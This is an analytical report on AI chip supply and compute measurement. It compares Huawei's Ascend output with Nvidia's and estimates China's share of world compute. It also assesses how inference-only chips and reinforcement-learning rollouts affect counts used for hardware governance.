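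The 950 is slower at arithmetic than the 910C, the chip it replaces, with a TPP of about 8,000 against 12,000. McGuire takes this as a sign that Chinese factories are struggling to make powerful chips. Epoch AI gives a similar explanation. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processor dies, while the 950 depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose process is less mature. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei probably shrank each of the chip's two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres to get more working ones.

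The table compares the two versions running the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, with roofline limits for each chip in a group of eight. The 950DT figures are for a 96 GB version, which Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026.

| Tokens per second per chip | H100 | 950PR | 950DT (96 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading new input (prefill) | 14,100 | 7,100 | 7,100 |
| Decode, conversations of 4,000 tokens | 2,200 | 1,100 | 2,700 |
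| Decode, conversations of 128,000 tokens | 69 | 35 | 85 |

The 950DT decodes about 2.5 times as fast as the 950PR but is no better at prefill, so using it for prefill wastes its memory.

Price comparisons also depend on what the buyer needs. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, a dollar buys the same memory bandwidth on either chip, but 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic on the B300.

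### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations multiplies each chip's TPP by the number made. Estimates of Huawei's production varied widely, so McGuire used a median case based on the top of the published range and a high case with twice as many chips.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
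| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's TPP as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's share is under 3% and falls to 1% by 2027. McGuire assumes that Huawei's 2026 chips are half 910Cs and half 950s, and that its 2027 chips are all 950s. Each new Nvidia chip makes up 20% of the company's production in its first year and 80% in its second.

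Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, closer to McGuire's high case than to the low one. It expects 1.5 million in 2026, halfway between the two. Epoch converts the 2026 chips to 880,000 H100e, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. It puts the share at no more than 6% even at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

McGuire's comparison uses advertised speeds and leaves out every other chipmaker. McGuire expects that correcting for this would widen the American lead, since Google makes far more AI compute than Huawei's Chinese rivals do.

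It compares memory bandwidth only chip by chip, but we can use the same production numbers to estimate total bandwidth. If 80% of Nvidia's 2025 chips were Blackwells and the rest were H200s, Nvidia's total is 33 million terabytes per second. Huawei's high case is 2.6 million, or about 8% of Nvidia's total, compared with 5% when measured by TPP. For 2026, the high case is 7% to 10%, depending on how many of the 950s have the slower memory.

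### Why a shortage of HBM hurts inference most

Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A teardown of the 910C found HBM from Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to mass-produce HBM. In 2026 Nvidia will have about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese factories.

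Without HBM or a substitute, Huawei can't finish a chip, however many processors it has. For the 950PR it found a substitute, probably LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower and which CXMT makes in large amounts. Epoch AI's estimates of the 2026 chips, combined with the specifications above, give these totals:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | Arithmetic speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
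| 950PR | Chinese non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 380,000 H100e | 1.2 million TB/s |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 H100e | 1.4 million TB/s |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 H100e | 1.0 million TB/s |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 H100e | 0.3 million TB/s |

The 950PR supplies 44% of the arithmetic speed but only 31% of the bandwidth. If all 750,000 had the 950DT's memory, Huawei's total bandwidth for the year would be nearly 50% higher, with the same arithmetic speed. So the shortage reduces inference capacity both by limiting how many chips Huawei makes and by leaving half of them poor at decode.

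The smuggling rows are shaky. Epoch AI inferred the amounts from unusually high revenue at two memory distributors, and calls the result highly speculative.

Even with the slower memory, Huawei's output is somewhat closer to Nvidia's by bandwidth than by arithmetic speed. Its 2026 chips have a combined bandwidth of 3.9 million terabytes per second, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 68 million for Nvidia's. Huawei's total is therefore nearly 6% of Nvidia's by bandwidth, but less than 4% by arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's own bandwidth comparison counts only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM. On that basis, Huawei's output is 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, compared with about 0.5% and 1% by arithmetic speed.

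As the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands, Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold by 2028. But by then Nvidia's chips will have about nine times as much computing power per gigabyte of HBM as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

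### Why Epoch AI gives both 5% and 10% for China

Epoch AI has published two figures for China's share of the world's compute, both measured by arithmetic speed. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the compute delivered since 2022 ended up in China.

The lower figure counts known sales. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's portion from its revenue from chips for China and counts every Ascend chip as Chinese-owned. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

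The higher figure comes from customs records and data on Chinese production. These sources track where chips end up, so the figure can include some that Nvidia never knowingly sold to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

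Adding the missing chips to the lower figure brings it close to the higher one. The table uses ChinaTalk's chip counts, Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025, and the world total of 21 million H100e.

| Chips counted | Running total | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million H100e | 5.5% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million H100e | 8.7% |
| Plus other Chinese makers' chips | 2.02 million H100e | 9.6% |

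The close match is partly luck. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e but ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the customs count probably covers part of 2026. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, which fits the median if they were a mix of Hoppers and Blackwells.

ChinaTalk's own figure, more than an eighth of the world's compute, is higher because it includes chips rented abroad. Most of those chips are American designs, so an American mechanism could cover their successors.

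### China's share by each count

The next table divides the compute inside China by source and adds memory bandwidth, for which the world total is 70 million terabytes per second. It uses the same assumptions as before about the bandwidth of smuggled chips and of chips from smaller Chinese makers.

| Source | Arithmetic speed | Share of world | Memory bandwidth | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
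| Huawei | 0.70 million H100e | 3.3% | 3.0 million TB/s | 4.3% |
| H20s | 0.22 million | 1.1% | 6.0 million | 8.5% |
| Other legal imports | 0.24 million | 1.1% | 1.2 million | 1.7% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 3.1% | 2.2 million | 3.2% |
| Other Chinese makers | 0.20 million | 1.0% | 1.9 million | 2.7% |
| Total | 2.0 million | 10% | 14 million | 20% |

Measuring compute by bandwidth doubles China's share, and most of the increase comes from the H20. Huawei's share rises by only one percentage point, because the 910C's ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic is close to the H100's.

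Across Epoch AI's range of estimates for smuggling, China's share is 8% to 14% measured by arithmetic speed and 19% to 25% measured by bandwidth. The weakest of the other inputs is the bandwidth of the smaller Chinese makers' chips. Leaving those chips out would lower the 20% share by bandwidth to about 18%.

These shares would rise if China let in the H200s now stored in Hong Kong. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that U.S. records list the licensed chips as approved but not shipped. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong. Moving all of them to the mainland would add 30% to the arithmetic speed in the table and 20% to the bandwidth.

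Only the chips that Chinese companies design limit how much compute an American mechanism could eventually cover. These chips make up 4% of the world's arithmetic speed and 7% of its bandwidth, so a mechanism in every other chip would cover 96% of arithmetic speed and 93% of bandwidth. Reaching that coverage would take years, since the H20s and smuggled chips already in China are unlikely ever to get new hardware. If every chip outside China had the mechanism and none in China did, it would cover 90% of arithmetic speed and 80% of bandwidth.

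Huawei's production is growing more slowly than the world's. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold in 2026 and Huawei adds 880,000 H100e, Huawei's share of the stock's total arithmetic speed falls from 3.3% to 2.9%.

### Horinger and a frontier training run

A few percent of the world's compute is still a lot of chips, but whether they can train a frontier model depends on how many are in one place. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest sites, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia.

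Cottier and Bye worked from satellite images. The type, size and number of a building's cooling units show how much heat it can get rid of, and so how much power its computers can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Blurred fan blades and water vapour suggested that three of them were running. They assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier, which gave an estimate of 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.

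Horinger's estimated capacity is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Measured by memory bandwidth, the share would be 9% or 10% if Colossus 2 uses Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100e by early 2028.

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger site in the same region. It has 123,000 H100e of 910C chips, which ByteDance possibly owns and uses, and could reach 388,000 H100e by the third quarter of 2027. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the largest AI data centre of August 2024 at 80,000 H100e, about the size of Horinger today, and finds that the record has doubled every seven months since then.

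At 40% utilisation, Horinger could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 36 days, and Colossus 2 could finish it in less than three. But 40% may be too high, given the problems with Huawei's software. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. At 20% utilisation, Horinger would need ten weeks.

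There is also evidence that Chinese chips can support large training runs. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

An American mechanism could eventually cover 96% or 93% of the world's compute, depending on the denominator. Either way, the remaining chips are enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but too few to match the largest American runs. All the Ascends sold by the end of 2025 add up to 0.7 million H100e, while Colossus 2 alone has about 1.1 million.

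### Serving models at scale

Estimates of serving capacity are about twice as high when scaled by bandwidth as when scaled by arithmetic speed. An H100 can produce about 2,200 tokens per second running the 70-billion-parameter model with conversations of 4,000 tokens, and the systems in Epoch AI's earlier comparison reached 30% of their peak bandwidth. If all the chips in China ran this task, they could produce about 2.8 billion tokens per second scaling by bandwidth, or 1.3 billion scaling by arithmetic speed. Both figures are large relative to Epoch AI's estimate of demand, 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, though much of that demand is for bigger models and longer conversations.

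Huawei's chips matter more for bigger models, and the H20s matter less. Huawei connects 384 of its 910Cs in its CloudMatrix 384 system, which has more than twice the memory and bandwidth of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 rack. The weights of the trillion-parameter Kimi model would take up 1% of a CloudMatrix's memory. Under the assumptions of the earlier Kimi calculation, each 910C could produce about 700 tokens per second while giving each user 50 tokens per second. At the same speed per user, an H100 could produce 50 tokens per second and a GB300 could produce 1,710.

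If all 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count did this well, they would have roughly 4% to 7% of the world's capacity for agentic work, while the H20s would have 1% or 2%. That is an upper limit because the calculation ignores time lost to communication. Epoch AI finds too little evidence from real workloads to say how far Huawei's large systems make up for the 910Cs' disadvantage.

Chinese companies already divide their chips between training and inference. Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia and has no current plans to train on them. Together, those chips would match Horinger's arithmetic speed of 81,000 H100e and have nearly twice its memory bandwidth. They are half of the 950DTs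 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so DeepSeek may have to wait for the HBM they need.

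## Chips built only for inference

DeepSeek could in principle train on its 950DTs, even if it has no plans to. Other companies now design chips for running models and accept that they may be poor at training. OpenAI has one called Jalapeño, and Nvidia sells one based on technology from the start-up Groq. The American company Cerebras makes a chip out of an entire silicon wafer. It sells the chip for both training and inference, but its largest customer wants it for inference. Google has split its latest TPUs into training and inference versions.

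### Jalapeño

In June 2026, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, which OpenAI (2026) describes as a blank-slate design for language-model inference. Like the H100, it keeps the model in HBM. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, give its memory bandwidth as 15.4 terabytes per second, 4.6 times the H100's, and its 4-bit speed as 13,400 trillion operations per second. A processor die of similar size in Nvidia's Rubin generation reaches 17,500 trillion but draws 900 to 1,150 watts, while Jalapeño is rated at 700. OpenAI therefore gave up some peak arithmetic speed, which matters most in training, in exchange for lower power use.

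OpenAI published its own benchmark results in August 2026, in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. The headline figures are per kilowatt, based on each chip's power rating. The last column of the table converts them to output per chip.

| Model | Jalapeño, tokens/s per kW | Nvidia chip, tokens/s per kW | Ratio per kW | Ratio per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
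| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,400 | 45,000 (GB200) | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19,600 | 11,800 (GB300) | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,200 | 11,900 (GB300) | 1.5 | 0.8 |

On the two larger models, a Jalapeño produces less output than a GB300 and leads per watt only because its power rating is half as high. Reading the Kimi result as "one Jalapeño equals 1.5 GB300s" would therefore overstate the chip's output by a factor of about two. Its advantage is much clearer in single-user speed, where it runs Kimi at 694 tokens per second, compared with 182 on the GB300.

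These are a vendor's figures. Shan and colleagues watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory but did not run the full benchmark suite themselves. The requests had a fixed length of about 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, which is easier to tune for than the long coding sessions of AgentX. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reports that the peak lead in efficiency shrinks to about 1.5-fold if the GB300 predicts several tokens at once, which Jalapeño did not do in the tests. Rubin is a fairer comparison than Blackwell because it uses the same generation of HBM as Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues still find that Jalapeño produces more output per megawatt than Rubin did in the early results that Nvidia and CoreWeave published in July, and about the same per dollar.

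### Memory on the processor itself

Groq and Cerebras went further and built chips without HBM. These chips keep the model in static random-access memory (SRAM), which sits on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units. Nearly every processor has a little SRAM as working space. SRAM is extremely fast because the data barely has to travel, but it takes up far more room per bit than HBM and costs more.

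CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* compares the two kinds of memory in Nvidia's own chips. A Groq 3 chip has 150 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, compared with 22 for a Rubin. But the Rubin has 288 GB of memory, 576 times the Groq chip's 500 MB.

Cerebras fits more SRAM on each chip by making the chip much larger. Its current chip, the WSE-3, is about 21.5 centimetres on each side and has 44 GB of SRAM, with a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second. But Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras*, note that memory takes up half the wafer and that a single stack of HBM holds nearly as much, 36 GB. Newer manufacturing processes won't help much. Moving to one raised the wafer's capacity by only 10%, from 40 GB to 44 GB, and SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking since.

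### A 70-billion-parameter model on Groq chips

The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes up 70 GB with 8-bit weights. Using the figures that NVIDIA gives for the Groq 3:

- chips needed = 70 GB ÷ 0.5 GB = 140
- combined bandwidth = 140 × 150 TB/s = 21,000 TB/s

One H100 can hold the same weights and read them at 3.35 terabytes per second, which takes 21 milliseconds. The Groq chips together could read them in 3.3 microseconds, which would mean 300,000 tokens per second for one user.

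No system comes close to that. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on Groq 3 hardware running Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, with 100,000-token inputs. If the test used one full rack and 8-bit weights, reading the weights took less than one of the 291 microseconds spent on each token. By that estimate, the system used about 0.3% of its bandwidth, whereas the Blackwell systems in Epoch AI's comparison reached 30%. NVIDIA explains that when a system serves very few users, the fixed time needed to coordinate many chips can exceed the time saved by dividing the work among them.

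The 140 chips also have no room for a KV cache. Nvidia sells Groq chips in racks of 256, which leaves some memory for the cache. The table compares such a rack with an H100 server and with two Cerebras wafers, the fewest that can hold the weights.

| | 8 H100s | 256 Groq 3 chips | 2 Cerebras wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 640 GB | 128 GB | 88 GB |
| Bandwidth | 27 TB/s | 38,400 TB/s | 42,000 TB/s |
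| Memory left after the weights | 570 GB | 58 GB | 18 GB |
| Conversations of 4,000 tokens | about 430 | 44 | 13 |
| Conversations of 128,000 tokens | 13 | 1 | 0 |

Cerebras used four wafers for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, according to Xie and colleagues. The trillion-parameter Kimi model, at 500 GB, would need at least 12 wafers or 1,000 Groq chips just to hold the model, before allowing any memory for conversations. In another example from Xie and colleagues, a larger DeepSeek model needs 24 Cerebras systems. The same money would buy five racks of Nvidia GB300s, with roughly 100 times the memory. The GB300s could serve many more people, but would answer much more slowly.

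This is why Nvidia sells the Groq 3 as a companion to Rubin rather than a replacement for it. Rubin chips can do the prefill and pass the cache to Groq chips for decode. Alternatively, the Rubin chips can keep the cache and do the attention step, while the Groq chips do the rest of each layer. A small model on the Groq chips can also guess upcoming tokens, which a large model on the Rubin chips then checks.

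### Google's training and inference TPUs

Google announced two eighth-generation TPUs in April 2026, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. The two chips differ less than their labels suggest. The next table uses TPU specifications from Tom's Hardware and assumes that Jalapeño and the TPUs run half as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 4-bit.

| Chip | Main memory | 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) | Bandwidth | TB/s per H100e |
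|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | HBM | 3.2 | 6.5 TB/s | 2.1 |
| TPU 8i | HBM | 2.6 | 8.6 TB/s | 3.4 |
| Jalapeño | HBM | 3.4 | 15.4 TB/s | 4.5 |
| Groq 3 | SRAM | 0.6 | 150 TB/s | 240 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | SRAM | 7.9 | 21,000 TB/s | 2,700 |

The 8i has 80% of the 8t's arithmetic speed and almost exactly the H100's ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic. Jalapeño's ratio is slightly below that of the H200, which developers use for training. A regulator therefore can't identify inference chips by setting a threshold on this ratio. A threshold that excluded the H200 would catch the SRAM designs and the H20 but miss the 8i and Jalapeño.

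Google doesn't strictly divide work between its two eighth-generation TPUs, the 8t and the 8i. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both "can run various workloads". Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* assigns large-scale pretraining to the 8t, and inference and post-training, including reinforcement learning, to the 8i. Google has since announced two more versions. The 8i Max doubles the 8i's arithmetic speed and bandwidth, and the 8tx is mainly for confidential inference but also suits small-scale training.

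The clearest difference between the 8t and the 8i is how many chips Google links closely together. StorageReview reports 9,600 for the 8t and 1,152 for the 8i, although a wider network connects both kinds within a data centre.

### What each count makes of an SRAM chip

The table shows how many H100s a Cerebras wafer and a Groq rack are worth by four different counts.

| Count | One Cerebras wafer | One Groq 3 rack |
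|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | 8 | 160 |
| HBM bandwidth | 0 | 0 |
| Bandwidth including SRAM | 6,300 | 11,500 |
| Estimated output, 70-billion-parameter model | 6 | 70 |

The last row is a rough estimate for conversations of 4,000 tokens. It assumes that the systems are full and that each user gets 2,000 tokens per second on Cerebras and 3,400 on Groq, compared with a total of 2,200 tokens per second for each H100. The Cerebras and Groq speeds are generous, because the systems reached them on models that need less work per token.

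Leaving SRAM out gives these chips no inference capacity, which is wrong, but including it overstates the wafer's output about 1,000-fold and the Groq rack's more than 150-fold. The roofline rule explains part of the overstatement. A wafer can perform only 0.74 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, while decode with 8-bit weights needs at least two, even for one user. Arithmetic therefore limits the wafer's output, and at least 63% of its bandwidth goes unused. Memory capacity also limits how many users the wafer can serve.

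For chips built only for inference, arithmetic speed is the best of the three simple measures of inference capacity. Epoch AI cautions that H100e figures are most accurate for training. That is sensible advice for ordinary chips, but for inference-only chips the figures are more accurate for inference than for training.

But total output doesn't measure the speed each user gets, which customers also pay for. Users of the full H100 server get about 40 tokens per second each, while the Cerebras users get 2,000. If a regulator is concerned about agents that can act faster than people can respond, a few very fast chips deserve more weight than their share of the world's token output.

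The choice of count can decide what a coverage share looks like even within one building. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang suggested installations with up to 25% Groq chips. Suppose a data centre has three racks of 72 Rubins for every Groq rack, and that only the Rubins carry a governance mechanism:

| Count | Coverage share |
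|---|---|
| HBM bandwidth | 100% |
| Memory capacity | 99.8% |
| Arithmetic speed | 92% |
| Bandwidth including SRAM | 11% |

The DRAM-bandwidth limit in the January 2026 export rule also does not count SRAM bandwidth, so a Groq 3, with a TPP of about 9,800, would qualify for case-by-case review.

Groq chips could also distort estimates of the world total. Epoch AI's published counts leave out Cerebras and the formerly independent Groq, but Groq sales are now part of Nvidia's revenue. Dividing that revenue by GPU prices would wrongly count Groq racks as GPUs, unless Nvidia reports Groq and GPU sales separately.

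### Could they take part in frontier training?

Number formats are probably not the main obstacle to training on these chips. Developers train in 16-bit and increasingly in 8-bit arithmetic. Cerebras wafers support 16-bit, and ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA* notes that 8-bit is the lowest precision the Groq 3 offers. Jalapeño's main arithmetic units use formats in which a block of low-precision numbers shares one scaling factor, so OpenAI might have to adapt its training methods to train on it.

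Memory is a much bigger problem for the SRAM chips. Training software has to store corrections and running averages for every parameter. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with one byte for 8-bit inference. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 1.1 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 14 H100s, 26 Cerebras wafers or 2,240 Groq chips, not counting the intermediate results that training also has to keep. A trillion-parameter model would fill 32,000 Groq chips.

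The speed of links between chips varies widely by design. A Cerebras wafer can exchange only 150 GB per second with outside hardware, a sixth of the H100's figure, although it calculates far faster. To be fully used, it would have to perform about 104,000 operations for each byte it sends, compared with 1,100 for an H100. Xie and colleagues explain that this is hard to fix because every section of the wafer must be identical, so adding connections at the edge would also put useless copies of them in the middle.

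Groq chips have fast links within a rack. Jalapeño chips also have good links, and OpenAI can join 2,048 of them in one high-speed network. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, such a group would need about seven months for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A faster run would need several groups. Outside the high-speed network, eight Jalapeños share a connection of 400 gigabits per second, while each H100 in a large training cluster typically has its own connection of that speed.

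Software is a weaker barrier to training than it looks, at least for OpenAI. Each new family of models needs its own low-level code on Jalapeño, and training would need more such code to calculate the corrections to the weights. But OpenAI reports that its coding agent, Codex, helped the team get high performance within two months from three open models that were not in the chip's original production plan. Shan and colleagues also saw the chip run the video game Doom and a 32-bit fluid simulation, both written by Codex.

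Cerebras has the best record in training. Its software accepts models written in PyTorch, the most common AI programming framework. Cerebras says in its share prospectus that many customers finished training more than ten times faster than on GPU systems of the same generation, but it does not name those customers when making the claim. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* that Cerebras trained its Cerebras-GPT models on its own chips. The largest of these, from 2023, has 13 billion parameters and took roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, about 5,000 times less than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

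There is no comparable public example for Groq chips or Jalapeño. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't design Jalapeño for training and still depends heavily on Nvidia and others.

It seems reasonable to leave Groq chips out of the training denominator and to list Cerebras wafers separately. Jalapeño also belongs outside the denominator for now, though that could change if OpenAI writes training software and installs better links between groups. The TPU 8i should stay in because it has most of the TPU 8t's arithmetic speed and Google already intends it for post-training, which includes generating rollouts for reinforcement learning.

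### Are there enough of them to matter?

OpenAI has made the largest known commitment to SRAM chips. Cerebras (2026) announced in January that OpenAI would deploy 750 megawatts of its systems in stages, starting this year. Xie and colleagues report that the deployment runs until 2028 and that OpenAI has an option on another 1,250 megawatts. Each wafer draws about 25 kilowatts, so 750 megawatts could power at most about 30,000 wafers, and fewer if it must also power cooling and other equipment.

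Shan and colleagues report that the next goal for Jalapeño is 100 megawatts. Production should increase gradually during 2027, with most of the chips arriving late in the year. In the longer term, OpenAI plans to deploy gigawatts of capacity over several generations of the chip. The Decoder reports that Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of the chips. Each Jalapeño needs 1.18 kilowatts in total, including supporting equipment, according to Tom's Hardware.

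| | Chips | Arithmetic speed | HBM bandwidth | Bandwidth including SRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, 750 megawatts | up to 30,000 | 0.24 million H100e | 0 | 630 million TB/s |
| Jalapeño, 100 megawatts | 85,000 | 0.29 million H100e | 1.3 million TB/s | 1.3 million TB/s |
| Jalapeño, 1 gigawatt | 850,000 | 2.9 million H100e | 13 million TB/s | 13 million TB/s |
| World, end of 2025, without SRAM chips | | 21 million H100e | 70 million TB/s | 70 million TB/s |

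The 30,000 wafers would have nine times the bandwidth of all the HBM chips in the world at the end of 2025. If all those HBM chips carried a mechanism and the wafers didn't, coverage would be 99% by arithmetic speed but only 10% by bandwidth including SRAM. Yet the wafers' combined memory would be about 1,300 terabytes, no more than that of 64 GB300 racks. A single customer's order could thus greatly distort a global bandwidth count while adding around 1% to the world's arithmetic speed.

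A gigawatt of Jalapeños would add more, equal to 14% of the arithmetic speed of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and 19% of its HBM bandwidth. But most of those chips can't arrive before late 2027. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the full gigawatt would then make up about 2% of its arithmetic speed.

Nvidia has not published unit sales for the Groq 3. In August, it announced that the system was in full production and that Nebius was the first AI cloud provider to adopt it.

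Google's chips are the ones that could substantially change a training denominator. Epoch AI estimated TPU shipments in one quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100e, more than eight times the whole Cerebras commitment. Google hasn't said how it will divide production between the 8t and the 8i. If shipments continued at that rate and 8i chips made up half of the compute, a regulator who excluded them because they are labeled for inference would remove a million H100e from the training denominator every quarter.

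## Reinforcement learning and inference scaling: when inference hardware raises capability

A regulator can safely leave inference chips out of a training denominator only if those chips don't help train frontier models. Reinforcement learning makes this doubtful. In this kind of training, a model runs inference to generate attempts at tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training process makes the successful ones more likely.

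Reinforcement learning is now a major part of building reasoning models. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi k1.5 as models that learned to reason this way.

### One step on a 70-billion-parameter model

Each step starts with a batch of tasks. In one set-up, from Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, a batch has 512 tasks and the model attempts each one 16 times. The step has three parts:

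1. The model generates 8,192 attempts, called rollouts.
2. A program checks each answer or runs the code, or another model judges the attempt.
3. The training software updates the weights and sends the new ones to the chips that generate rollouts.

A common method scores each rollout against the others for the same task:

advantage = (score − average score for the task) ÷ standard deviation of those scores

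The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update, although generating the rollouts takes just as much compute.

*Jet-RL* (2026) matches these parts to familiar workloads. Generation is mostly decode, so memory usually limits it. A model that scores rollouts reads finished text in parallel, which is prefill. The update is ordinary training. Arithmetic usually limits both the scoring model and the update. Scoring with a simple program may not need an AI chip.

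Generation needs little arithmetic but a lot of time. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6, because the backward pass, which computes the corrections, takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. If a second model of the same size processes each token for scoring, that adds another 2, and generation is then 20% of the arithmetic.

The table shows the estimated time an H100 spends on each token with the 70-billion-parameter model. The estimates assume that generation runs on eight-chip servers with 8-bit weights and reaches 30% of peak bandwidth, as in Epoch AI's benchmark comparison. They also assume that scoring and updates run in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

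| | Rollouts of 8,000 tokens | Rollouts of 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | 1.5 ms | 5.9 ms |
| Scoring | 0.35 ms | 0.35 ms |
| Updating | 1.1 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Generation's share of the time | 52% | 81% |

Each token takes longer in long rollouts because of their larger caches.

### Measured shares of the time

Measurements of the share of reinforcement learning training time spent on generation cover much the same range. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91% for a maths model and 84% for a coding model when responses could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% at 32,000 tokens or more. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% on requests resembling ordinary use and 58% on a version with longer reasoning.

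Training agents, which act over many turns, also involves other work, such as starting up software environments. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter coding agent on 32 H800s. An average step took 366 seconds, of which generation took 54%, the update 23% and starting the environments 15%. When some environments failed to start properly, the average rose to 513 seconds.

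These percentages overstate how much work the chips do during generation. In the simplest systems, the update can't begin until the longest rollout finishes, so chips that finish earlier sit idle. *History Rhymes* found that the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

Developers reduce this waiting by running generation and updates at the same time on separate chips. The rollouts then come from slightly out-of-date weights, which can harm learning if the weights fall too far behind. *OrchestrRL* (2026) describes a system of 72 H800s, with 40 for generation and 32 for updates. Alibaba used RollArt on more than 3,000 GPUs to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, with five GPUs for generation for every one for updates. Even then, the update chips spent up to 62% of a step waiting for rollouts.

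Once the two jobs run on separate chips, the chips no longer have to be the same kind.

### H20s beside H800s

The H800 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, so it is a strong training chip to pair with the H20, which has plenty of memory bandwidth for its price. *StreamRL* (2025) reports an early test of this pairing on a 7-billion-parameter model. Moving generation to 32 H20s in another data centre and keeping updates on H800s multiplied throughput per dollar of hardware by 1.23 to 1.31.

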